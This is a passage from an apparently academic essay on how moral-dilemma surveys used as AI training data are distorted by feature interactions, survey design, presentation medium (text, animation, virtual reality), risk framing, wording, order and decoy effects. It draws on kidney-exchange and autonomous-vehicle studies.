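A survey that leaves out legality reports only one share for children and one for adults, and both depend on the crossings respondents imagine. If everyone pictures a legal crossing, the shares are 80% and 60%, and age appears to make a difference of 20 points. If everyone pictures a realistic mix with 90% of crossings legal, the shares are 79% and 56%, a difference of 23 points.

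Respondents may also make different assumptions about legality for different pedestrians. They might picture a child running into the road against the light, but an adult crossing legally. If everyone does this, the survey compares 70% with 60%, and the age effect shrinks to 10 points. If everyone assumes the opposite, it compares 80% with 20%, and the effect grows to 60 points. Stating legality and varying it independently of age keeps the average effect between 20 and 50 points. When a survey leaves legality out, the average can fall outside that range, and researchers can't tell from the answers what respondents assumed.

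The damage also affects decisions. A program might learn from this survey that 60% of people would spare an adult, then apply that figure to an adult crossing illegally, whom only 20% of respondents would spare. Even if the program had a sensor that detected red lights, it would have no weight to attach to the sensor's output.

### What it costs to keep interactions

The surest way to keep interactions is to give every combination of features its own score, but the number of combinations makes this hard. Three yes-or-no features produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles, which form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. Nine features produce 512 profiles and 130,816 pairs. If each person judged 28 pairs, covering every pair once would take 4,672 people. The kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues collected 289 judgments of each of its 28 pairs. Collecting that many for each of the 130,816 pairs would take about 1.35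 million people.

A model can also keep some interactions and drop others. With nine features, an additive model has nine weights, a model that adds an interaction for every pair of features has 45, and a model with every possible interaction, including those among three or more features, has 511. Models with only pairwise interactions are a common compromise because 45 weights are manageable, but estimating them still takes far more data than estimating nine.

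The reason is that an interaction is a difference between differences. Suppose N people each judge one pedestrian, with equal numbers judging each of the four kinds, and let σ stand for how much individual answers vary. To estimate the average effect of age, researchers compare the half of the sample who judged a child with the half who judged an adult. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the estimate, is

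√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To estimate the interaction, they need all four groups separately, and each contains only a quarter of the sample:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the age effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the age effect, the ratio of the interaction to its standard error is only a quarter of the same ratio for the age effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so raising the interaction's ratio to match takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

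If answers are split fairly evenly, a survey needs about 196 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 20 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction of 10 points with the same reliability takes 3,136. The difference is smaller in the pedestrian example, where the 30-point interaction is nearly as large as the 35-point average effect and takes about five and a half times as many respondents to detect. A survey that recruited just enough people to detect its average effects will usually miss smaller interactions, so its failure to find any is weak evidence that the features' effects simply add together.

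### Eight kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues could score whole profiles because they used only three patient attributes. When 100 people suggested attributes to consider, age received 80 mentions, health-related behaviour 53 and general health 44. Dependents came next with only 18, so the researchers stopped at three. They had used age as an example in the instructions, which probably added to its total. Adding dependents as a fourth yes-or-no attribute would have raised the number of pairs of profiles from 28 to 120.

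Comparing their separate profile scores with their additive version gives a direct check on additivity. The logarithms of the separate scores show how much it hurt a patient to be 70 rather than 30, for each combination of the other two attributes:

| Other attributes of both patients | Weight of being 70 | Estimated chance that a respondent chooses the younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Light drinker, no other major illness | −2.66 | 93% |
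| Light drinker, skin cancer in remission | −2.28 | 91% |
| Heavy drinker, no other major illness | −2.21 | 90% |
| Heavy drinker, skin cancer in remission | −2.56 | 93% |

The additive version gives age a single weight of −2.42, which implies a 92% chance in all four rows. That figure is never off by more than two percentage points, so an additive model would have worked almost as well here. This supports additive weights, although the evidence comes from three attributes with two values each.

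The small remaining differences have an odd pattern. Age, drinking and cancer each matter most when the other two attributes are both good or both bad, which is an interaction among three features. The pairwise interactions are close to zero on average, so adding only those would hardly improve the additive model. Perhaps the pattern arises because respondents agreed so strongly about the best and worst profiles that the model gave those profiles more extreme scores. It may also be partly chance, since Freedman and colleagues report no margins of error for the scores.

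The pooled scores also can't show whether individuals combine attributes in opposite ways. If half the respondents thought heavy drinking mattered more in a young patient and half thought it mattered more in an old one, the two interactions would cancel out.

*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) reuses the same comparisons to account for disagreement between people. Its model adds up three feature weights, but treats them as varying across the population and estimates their distribution. Each time a patient and donor enter the simulated exchange, the program draws new weights from that distribution. In 50 simulated five-year runs, the patients it matched ranked higher on average under the sampled preferences than those matched by the earlier algorithm, which used fixed scores.

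The two models keep different information from the same answers. The eight fixed scores preserve interactions between features but merge everyone into a single ranking. Freedman's weights vary from person to person, which preserves disagreement, but the model assumes that each person judges by adding up the weights. A model could preserve both interactions and disagreement, but it would have to estimate seven numbers per person instead of three, from 28 answers each.

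Whole-profile scores also become impractical when attributes take more than two values. Freedman and colleagues say that a real exchange would need more than two ages. If each of their three attributes took five values, there would be 125 profiles and 7,750 pairs, so designers who want many features, or realistic ranges for a few, usually use additive weights instead.

### Asking about only some of the profiles

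When profiles have many features, designers often ask about only a carefully chosen fraction of the possible profiles. Such a design can look perfectly balanced and still confound two effects, meaning that no analysis of the answers can tell them apart.

Suppose the pedestrian survey also varies whether the pedestrian is running or walking, and no respondent cares. There are now eight profiles. To save money, the designer asks about four:

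| Pedestrian | Share who spare |
|---|---|
| Child, legal, running | 80% |
| Adult, illegal, running | 20% |
| Child, illegal, walking | 70% |
| Adult, legal, walking | 60% |

Each value of each feature appears twice, once with each value of every other feature. But the runners average 50% and the walkers 65%, so an additive model gives running a weight of −15 points. Under this design, half of the interaction between age and legality becomes a weight for running, which is morally irrelevant.

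The additive model now fits all four percentages exactly, because it has four numbers with which to match four answers, so there is no poor fit to warn of a problem. Its errors appear only in the four profiles that nobody judged. It predicts that 45% would spare an adult who runs across legally, when the true share is 60%, and its predictions for the other three are also off by 15 points.

Asking about the other four profiles would remove the confusion. Drawing profiles at random for each respondent would too, because all eight would then appear. Surveys with more features don't need every profile. For nine yes-or-no features, a well-chosen set of 128 out of 512 profiles is enough to estimate all the main effects and all 36 pairwise interactions separately, as long as interactions among three or more features are negligible. The kidney scores show, in a small case, that this assumption can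 fail.

### Choosing interactions in advance

Few surveys can measure every interaction, so designers should decide which ones to measure before collecting data. If a researcher tests all 36 pairwise interactions among nine features at the 5% level and none is real, about two will still look significant on average. These false positives are hard to recognize when the researcher searches the answers first and reports whatever stands out.

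Interviews, adopted codes and moral theory can all suggest which features might interact. Any theory that excuses children for breaking rules predicts that age and legality will interact. In the kidney interviews, some participants described another interaction: they considered dependents only when patients' expected years of life were close. With nine features, a designer who picks two such pairs needs 11 weights instead of the 45 needed to include every pair. The designer must then include every combination of the features in those pairs in the survey, in large enough numbers, and can treat the rest as additive.

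If an interaction is large, the designer can also look for the finer description that Oddie would recommend. In the pedestrian example, no two yes-or-no features add up to the four percentages, but three do. The percentage starts at 60% for an adult crossing legally, rises 20 points for a child, falls 10 for an illegal crossing, and falls another 30 if an adult crosses illegally. The third feature only restates the interaction unless it stands for something broader, such as knowingly taking a risk. If it does, the designer could describe that broader feature directly and check whether it also explains judgments about teenagers, or about adults who didn't see the light.

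The mix of cases needs a separate decision, because a realistic mix measures interactions poorly. If 90% of the survey's crossings are legal, so few people judge the illegal ones that estimating the interaction takes about 2.8 times as many respondents as it would with an even split. Asking about legal and illegal crossings equally often usually works better. The age effect can then be estimated for each and the two estimates weighted by the real proportions: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 points. The even split needs about 64% more respondents than the realistic mix to measure this average equally precisely, but it also gives a usable estimate for the rare illegal crossings.

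Researchers should publish the effect of age separately for legal and illegal crossings, along with the mix of cases they used, so that developers can adjust the average when circumstances change without repeating the survey. If the program moves to a city where 40% of pedestrians cross illegally, for example, the average becomes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32 points. A developer who has only the published average of 35 can't make this correction.

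## Presenting the case: text, pictures, virtual reality and uncertain outcomes

A designer can write "a pedestrian" in a text survey without specifying the person's sex or age. An animation of the same scene has to show someone who looks male or female, young or old, and respondents may react to those details. Changing the medium can therefore change the features of a case even when the designer means to keep them fixed.

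Text is cheap to produce, and designers can use it to state facts that are hard to show, such as a defective wire in the brakes. Readers have to imagine the rest, and *Goodness behind a wheel*, a paper on simulated traffic, argues that what they imagine depends on their knowledge, language skills and culture. Bird's-eye icons, as in the Moral Machine, show where everyone is standing but turn each person into a symbol of a type. Video adds movement, so viewers can judge how fast the car is going and whether a pedestrian looked before stepping out. In virtual reality, a headset places respondents inside a scene that runs in real time, so they usually have to decide within seconds.

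### Drawings and animations

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, recruited two groups of university students about a year apart. One group (103 students) saw black-and-white line drawings of traffic scenes, and the other (101 students) watched colour 3D animations of the same scenes. Each scene came in a dangerous version and a safer one. Both groups also read a short description, then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant ten considerations, such as physical harm and arriving on time, were to what the car should do.

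In the safer scenes, students who watched animations cared less about damage to the car (about 3.1 against 3.8) and slightly more about physical harm (3.77 against 3.58). In the dangerous scenes, they gave more weight to a pedestrian's moral responsibility for the risk (3.55 against 3.12). Gros and colleagues interpret the pattern as more utilitarian, that is, more concerned with reducing total harm. But the animation group also rated social status higher (1.79 against 1.47 in the safer scenes), which is hard to explain as a concern about harm. Apart from damage to the car, every statistically significant difference was an increase, so the animations may simply have led students to rate more considerations as relevant.

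The animations may also have changed what students believed about the facts. In the drawings group, 60% of judgments correctly classed the safer scenes as low-risk, compared with 50% in the animation group. Someone who expects a collision has reason to care less about the car's bodywork. The study can't separate these explanations, because the two versions differed in colour, depth, background detail and movement. The animations also didn't bring out more relevant features that the researchers had missed, as eight people in each group suggested one.

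### The same choices in text and virtual reality

Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure*, varied the parts of the presentation more carefully. Participants repeatedly chose which of two obstacles a car should spare. The obstacles included children, adults and elderly people, and the first study also included animals. In that study, 85 people judged 20 cases as 3D scenes from the driver's seat and 20 as words and simple markers on a grey background. About half wore a headset and had roughly four seconds to answer, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In the second study, 93 people wore headsets and had about four seconds for some choices and 1.2 to 1.6 seconds for others.

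Across all versions, participants spared children in about 90% of cases, elderly people in about 10% and females in about 60%. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality measure much the same thing. This is good evidence that text surveys can capture strong preferences about age, but the medium may still matter. The comparison between headset and screen was inconclusive, with a margin of error wide enough to include a substantial change in the weight participants gave to being elderly.

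That weight depended on whether participants saw an elderly person or read the word "elderly". In the second study, its overall value was −6.9, and it was 4.6 points less negative in the 3D scenes than in text. Perhaps the word made age seem like the only thing that mattered about the person. Some participants also found it harder to tell elderly figures from other adults in the 3D scenes, so the difference may reflect trouble recognizing age rather than a change in what they valued.

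The shortest time limits weakened the effects of age. Sütfeld and colleagues couldn't tell whether people pressed the wrong button, misidentified someone or had no time to finish thinking. Error alone would be enough to mislead a model. Suppose 90% of people would spare a child over an adult, but time pressure makes a fifth of the answers random. The share sparing the child falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and under the logistic rule the fitted weight falls from about 2.2 to 1.5. A model trained on these answers would treat age as less important, although nobody's values had changed.

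### Pushing a virtual man

Virtual reality made a much larger difference in the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 40 people to read the case or to act in it in virtual reality. Of the readers, 20% called pushing morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In virtual reality, 70% used a joystick to push the man. A second study with 60 members of the public had a similar result.

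*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including some on later versions of the experiment. In the studies below, the gap between text and virtual reality is always in the same direction, but its size ranges from about 12 to 53 percentage points.

| Study | Participants | Endorsed the sacrifice in text | Made the sacrifice in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
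| Francis and colleagues, first study | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, second study | 60 | 10% | 63% |
| Robotic device simulates the push | 40 | 41% | 54% |
| Comparison of reasons given | 107 | 31% | 43% |
| Pushing compared with a gesture (pushing results) | 82 | 18% | 53% |

The two groups in the original experiment differed in more than the medium. In the headset, a voice told participants that they could save the five by pushing the man, and the five shouted for help. The readers got neither prompt, and they judged an action instead of performing one. Francis and colleagues did rule out the input device as an explanation, because it made no detectable difference when 40 other people answered written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard.

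Francis and colleagues suggest that seeing the five people makes the result of doing nothing feel worse. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a later experiment that tested this by making the harm easier to see and hear, but participants' choices hardly changed. Emotional arousal doesn't explain the gap well either. Heart rates rose in the virtual footbridge scene but did not predict who pushed. Two studies used virtual versions of the ordinary trolley problem, where participants choose whether to divert the trolley. One linked arousal to fewer sacrifices, and the other linked it to more.

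### When deaths are no longer certain

Most of these dilemmas also simplify the outcome by making one side's death certain. As The Conversation points out, such choices show which person respondents would spare, but not how much worse they consider that person's death. Its example is a car that must take either a 10% chance of killing a child or a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If the pensioner's death counts as 1 and the child's as k, the expected harms are 0.1k and 0.5, which are equal when k is 5. Someone who counts the child's death as twice as bad would put the child at risk, while someone who counts it as ten times as bad would put the pensioner at risk. If the deaths were certain, both would give the same answer and spare the child.

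Multiplying harm by probability is itself a moral choice. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) compare a one-half chance that one person dies with a one-third chance that two people die. A utilitarian could defend the first option, which has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67), or the second, which gives a better chance that nobody dies.

Stated probabilities change people's answers. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants were asked to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but participants were less likely to do so when the driver's risk of injury was higher or the pedestrians' risk was lower. Pucci and Gagliardi describe another study in which 40 people decided whether to save themselves by killing others.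 Even when refusing meant certain death, they refused in slightly more than half of the scenarios. They refused more often as their chance of surviving a refusal rose, and the increase was already significant at a 25% chance.

Krügel and Uhl studied risks closer to those of ordinary driving. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles and let them move it left or right in 99 steps. The middle position made a collision least likely. Moving closer to one vehicle raised the chance of hitting it, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

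On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. They did so even when they imagined sitting in the self-driving car, although leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. The adjustment was small. When the number of passengers changed from one on each side to five on one side and one on the other, the average position moved by about nine of the 99 steps, or six to seven when participants imagined themselves in the self-driving car. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% knew that the middle was safest, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result.

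Earlier studies in which death was certain found that people preferred to ride in cars that protected them at all costs. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic when outcomes are risky. Their survey can't establish this alone, because none of its scenarios involved certain death and its slider allowed small concessions that a choice between two deaths does not. The 40-person study supports their conclusion more directly because it varied the chance of survival within one design, though neither study put anyone in actual danger.

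Respondents may also care about the manoeuvre itself. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,638 people's judgments of cars in situations where the probabilities were known or unknown. According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve*, participants chose either to brake and stay in the lane or to swerve. Meder and colleagues report a preference for defaults. A model needs a separate weight for the manoeuvre to reproduce this preference. The survey also needs cases with different probabilities to show when a lower risk outweighs it.

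### Choices with real consequences

A virtual choice is still hypothetical, because nobody gets hurt. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, therefore gave people a choice they believed was real. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, 192 students first answered hypothetical dilemmas online. A week or two later, they came to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They could let the five mice receive a shock or redirect it to the single mouse. The shocks were fake. The students' hypothetical answers did not predict their choices, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision.

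Four published replies challenged the study. Evans and Brandt (2019) objected to its statistical analysis. In a separate group that answered a hypothetical version of the mouse dilemma, the earlier answers did predict choices. Each step up in a person's earlier preference for the greater good multiplied the odds of choosing to shock the single mouse by 2.14. With the seemingly real shocks, this odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. But the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 2.7 around the 1.35, which includes both no relationship and one as strong as in the hypothetical group. The difference between the two ratios could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice*, responded that they included the smaller hypothetical group only as a basic validity check.

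Other replies argue that hypothetical dilemmas do not have to predict behaviour. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, argue that the dilemmas are valuable because they let researchers compare cases and ask, for example, why people approve of diverting a trolley but not of pushing a man. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer*, also argue that research on judgments can have value even if it fails to predict behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of using the dilemmas to find out which features matter, but a weaker defence of using them for training data, because the developer also needs those features to work the same way in the machine's setting. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, found that moving a trolley problem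 to a more familiar setting reversed one such contrast, the effect of the acting person's role on judgments.

Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the mouse study was not the first to make this comparison, and cite three earlier papers of their own. In one of them, Gold and colleagues also staged some of their scenarios in a laboratory, where participants judged decisions that were really being made.

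### Whether a richer presentation is more valid

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* argues that picture surveys have only limited value if people's preferences in them don't match their preferences in more realistic settings such as virtual reality. That conclusion follows only if virtual reality comes closer to what the designer wants to measure.

If the designer wants to know what people would really do, the evidence that virtual reality comes closer than a written question is weak. In a 40-person study that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, virtual reality raised the average share of sacrifices in trolley-type cases from 76% to 95%. This shows that the medium affects people's choices, but not which medium comes closer to real behaviour. The mouse experiment can't settle that either, because it compared a seemingly real choice with questionnaire answers, not virtual ones. Designers therefore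 can't assume that a virtual choice lies between a written answer and a real one.

Realism can also cause errors unrelated to values. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a driving simulation in which 32 people had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When the alternative was to hit one pedestrian, 43% avoided a group of five, and when the other path was empty, only 62.5% did. Presumably nobody preferred hitting five people to hitting no one, so many drivers failed to do what they wanted. Without the empty path as a comparison, a researcher might have mistaken the 43% for a moral preference.

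Even a perfect record of how people behave may be the wrong thing to train a machine on. Krügel and Uhl argue that drivers in real traffic put their immediate interests before their principles, while a self-driving car could follow principles that people chose beforehand. On this view, answers that people give calmly to a written question can be better training data than their reactions in a simulation that accurately reproduces panic.

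The best argument for a richer medium than text is that it can supply facts and remind respondents of people they might overlook. In the 107-person footbridge study, participants in virtual reality more often explained their choices by referring to the people involved, while those who read a text version more often mentioned consequences for themselves. A designer can test whether added facts explain a difference between media. Suppose respondents judge a pedestrian more harshly after watching a video that shows him stepping out without looking than after reading a text that omits this. The designer can add that fact to the text and ask a new group. If their answers match those from the video, the original text left out something relevant. If a gap remains, it may come from vividness, time pressure or another visible detail missing from the text.

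### Choosing a presentation

To study how human drivers react, a designer needs a simulator with realistic time limits and trials, such as one with an empty lane, that show how often people fail to do what they intend. For rules that a machine will follow, it usually makes more sense to show the case from an observer's viewpoint and let people take their time. Gros and colleagues chose animation over virtual reality because they didn't want participants to judge as a driver or pedestrian. A short animation that respondents can replay is useful when speed or distance matters, but the designer should also state the important facts in words and ask what respondents thought they saw.

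Large surveys will mostly remain on ordinary screens, because virtual reality needs special equipment and takes longer to build and run. A designer can show a smaller group the same cases in a headset and check which weights change. Designers can also make text more engaging without adding pictures. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* replaced trolley problems with dilemmas from historical events, and participants spent longer on them and took them more seriously. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* adapted 13 dilemmas of this kind to make their consequences uncertain.

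Sparse cases with certain outcomes still suit a designer who wants to isolate one moral distinction. Stoner and Swartwood defend such cases in philosophy on similar grounds, arguing that the cases are meant to shape particular beliefs, not to model real decisions. But if a program will act on probabilities, the survey should vary them, because the program needs to learn the size of the trade-off. If the designer wants to know what people would give up themselves, some choices should have real consequences for them. For traffic cases, Krügel and Uhl suggest doing this safely by giving participants money and taking some of it away whenever "their" car has a collision.

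## Wording, order and repetition: when the same dilemma gets different answers

A framing effect occurs when changing the description or order of cases changes people's judgments, although the morally relevant facts stay the same. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. In one version, the first plan would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version described the same outcomes in terms of deaths. Under the first plan, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) recounts that 72% of Tversky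 and Kahneman's participants chose the certain plan in the first version, but only 22% did in the second.

A model fitted only to the first version would learn a strong preference for the certain plan, and one fitted only to the second would learn a strong preference against it. Under the logistic rule, the certain plan leads by about 0.94 in the first version and trails by about 1.27 in the second. The gap of 2.2 is nearly as large as the weight for being 70 rather than 30 in the kidney survey (2.42). If half the respondents saw each version, 47% of the pooled answers would favor the certain plan. A model fitted to those answers would learn almost no preference for or against certainty, although each group had a strong one.

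Within each version, both plans use the same wording, so a fixed bonus for the word "saved" would cancel out. The wording affects answers by changing how much weight respondents give to certainty, and a model that leaves out the wording averages that weight across the versions.

### Saving, killing and blaming

Some critics doubt that the two versions convey the same information. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will survive, which would make the certain plan look better than it does in the other version. Stating both numbers, 200 saved and 400 dead, removes most of this ambiguity.

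McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants to estimate how much such wording affects moral judgments. In experiments that showed each version to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. On a question that splits people evenly, the versions would differ by roughly 20 percentage points. Experiments with the unmodified disease problem averaged 0.55, or about 22 points, so the original gap of 50 points is unusually large.

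The published record also seemed to lack small studies with weak effects. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical studies to make up for this, the average effect fell to 0.22, or about 9 points. That figure relies on a guess about unseen studies, but it is probably a better guide than the original experiment. McDonald and colleagues detected no difference between online and laboratory studies, so online moral surveys have no obvious protection from the effect.

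Similar changes in wording affect answers to the trolley problem. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that more people agreed to divert the trolley when the question described this as saving five people than when it described it as killing one. They also report that such effects were not always large and did not always appear. The kidney surveys described so far ask who should get the kidney, but they could present the same decision by asking which patient to turn down.

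The word respondents use to judge an act also affects their answers. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had online participants judge 15 short stories using one of four adjectives. They report that participants called acts "wrong" or "inappropriate" more readily than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This need not be a framing effect, because someone can consistently think an act is wrong without blaming the person who did it. Merging answers to these different questions into one set of labels would be a mistake. Researchers often treat such terms as synonyms, although *It's not right but it's permitted* describes the earlier evidence for doing so as mixed.

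### Order effects among philosophers

The order of cases in a survey can change people's answers. In a 2008 study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of participants called diverting a trolley morally acceptable when they judged it first, but only 78% did when they had first judged pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Opinions about pushing the man hardly changed with the order (46% and 48%). *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) lists these and many similar results. Perhaps people who have just rejected pushing the man want their next answer to be consistent.

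Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One comparison was between snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. According to Demaree-Cotton's table, 44% of non-academics judged the two equally in one order and 33% in the other. Among philosophers, the figures were 38% and 25%. Order also affected the philosophers' general principles. They were asked whether killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing as a side effect, and 62% agreed after first seeing cases of killing as a side effect, compared with 46% after first seeing cases of killing as a means.

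Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would weaken these effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Everyone judged two trolley-type cases, then chose between plans for two disasters, one described in terms of people saved and the other in terms of deaths.

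*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports that framing and order effects were substantial among philosophers and no smaller than among other academics. The effects were also no smaller among people who had to wait fifteen seconds before answering, who knew about framing effects, or who said they already had a stable opinion. Survey designers therefore can't count on experts, or on an instruction to think carefully, to remove the problem. Fifteen seconds is a weak test of reflection, though, and the study leaves open whether people would do better if they saw both descriptions of a case side by side and had to reconcile their answers.

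### How many judgments a frame changes

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who has worked on several of the kidney studies, used framing effects in 2008 to argue against the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any supporting argument. Framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, he argued, because opposite answers to the same question can't both be right. These effects occur in many circumstances, and people ought to know that they do. He concluded that in those circumstances, people need independent confirmation before trusting their moral intuitions.

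Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable intuitions need support, but replies that a frame makes an intuition unreliable only if it is likely enough to determine the answer. She estimates that likelihood from the difference between the percentages of people who give a particular answer in each version. One of her examples is a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron about a man who lies to sell a defective car. In it, 88% of respondents rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger when they judged the stranger case first, and 66% did when they judged the friend case first. She infers that a respondent had a 22% chance of giving a different answer in the other order.

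Across the framing effects Demaree-Cotton collected, people had an average 80% chance of giving the same answer when the framing changed. The remaining 20% is well below 45%, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of too much error. Demaree-Cotton adds that these experiments mostly use strange and difficult dilemmas, so people's judgments may change even less on questions where they have firm views.

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reply that Demaree-Cotton's collection leaves out many studies, and that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many people would change their answers. In the car example, if people moved only from "worse" to "not worse", 22 out of 100 would change. But if 34 moved that way and 12 moved the other way, the percentages would still be 88% and 66%, although 46 people had changed. The 22% is therefore a minimum, and Demaree-Cotton's 80% is the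 most favourable reading of the studies she used. However, her average leaves out comparisons in which researchers found no significant effect, and including them would raise it.

Her reply may successfully defend moral intuitions, but it doesn't make survey answers safe to train on. If 60% of people approve of an action in one version and 40% in the other, four out of five might still give the same answer to both. But the majority has reversed, and a larger sample would only make each contradictory result more precise. Andow also argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that frames may affect how strongly people hold an intuition even when they keep it. A survey that collects ratings would record that change, and training on those ratings would alter the model's weights.

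To count the people who change their answer between two versions of a dilemma, researchers have to show both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the case for considering some moral judgments unreliable had become stronger. The count also includes people who would have changed their answer anyway, so researchers need to compare it with the count from a group that sees the same version twice.

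### Adding an inferior option

Adding an option that nobody should want can also change which of the other options people choose. Suppose that rescue plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33, so both would save about ten people on average. If a third plan has a 40% chance of saving 22, it is plainly worse than A but not plainly worse than B, and more people tend to choose A. If the third plan is instead plainly worse than B, such as a 25% chance of saving 33, more people tend to choose B. Psychologists call this an attraction effect and the inferior option a decoy.

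Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested moral choices by giving the same people both versions of each dilemma. One of their experiments turned the gambles from a 1991 study by Wedell into rescue plans with the same numbers, and produced nearly the same pattern of choices. In Wedell's study, people were consistent in most pairs of questions but switched to whichever option the decoy favored in about 15 to 20% of pairs. Hao and Lewis also found attraction effects in dilemmas with non-numerical features, though the size of the effect varied, partly because people ranked the features differently. An option that was obviously a decoy to one person could therefore seem reasonable to another.

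Adding a decoy, an option similar to A but worse, can make people more likely to choose A over B. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal this attraction effect because they never include a third option. The usual extension of the logistic rule to three or more options excludes the effect, since it keeps the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B the same whatever else is available. If a program ranks five kidney patients using weights from pairwise comparisons, its top choice may therefore differ from the one the same respondents would make among all five. The respondents may not want the program to copy the effect, but the designer should know that it exists. Showing some respondents three options, with a decoy that is sometimes a worse version of A and sometimes a worse version of B, would measure it.

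### When the survey mentions the law

In a 2019 experiment reported in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, Huang varied one sentence about the law. He asked 952 American adults to imagine a driverless car that swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads towards two cyclists. Its computer can either hit them or crash the car into a ditch, and either choice will cause serious injuries. Some respondents read that the law requires the car to give priority to its passengers, others that it requires the car to minimize casualties, and others that the law doesn't address the choice. Everyone then learned that the computer had chosen the ditch, injuring the passenger, and judged that decision.

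| What respondents read about the law | Morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car must give priority to passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Car must minimize casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Law says nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

Changing the law from protecting passengers to minimizing casualties raised by about 14 points the share of respondents who called the sacrifice required. Many of the order effects were similar in size. Respondents had to pass a comprehension question about the law before judging the decision, which may have made the law seem more important than it would in ordinary life.

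The three versions describe different situations, whereas changing "saved" to "die" only rewords the same one. A passenger who got into the car when the law gave passengers priority could reasonably expect protection. Some respondents may also believe in a moral duty to obey the law, or take it as evidence of what society considers right. Huang lists several such reasons but did not design the study to separate them. For people who endorse one of these reasons, the law is a relevant feature, and the survey should state and vary it. A change in answer is a framing effect if the respondent thinks, on reflection, that the law has no bearing on whether Charlie acted rightly.

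A survey designer can ask respondents afterwards whether the law should count, and why. If answers to the dilemma shift just as much among those who say it should not, many respondents are probably relying on a consideration they would reject.

Whether to tell respondents the current law also depends on the survey's purpose. If the survey is for a car that must operate under that law, it makes sense to tell them. If lawmakers are using the survey to decide which law to pass, answers that follow the current law are circular. Huang warns of a feedback loop in which a law makes people approve more of decisions that comply with it, and so increases support for that law and others like it. Leaving the law out doesn't fully solve this, because respondents may assume that the rules for human drivers apply. Telling them that the law doesn't address the situation isn't neutral either, since it can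 suggest that any choice is acceptable.

### The same kidney cases over two weeks

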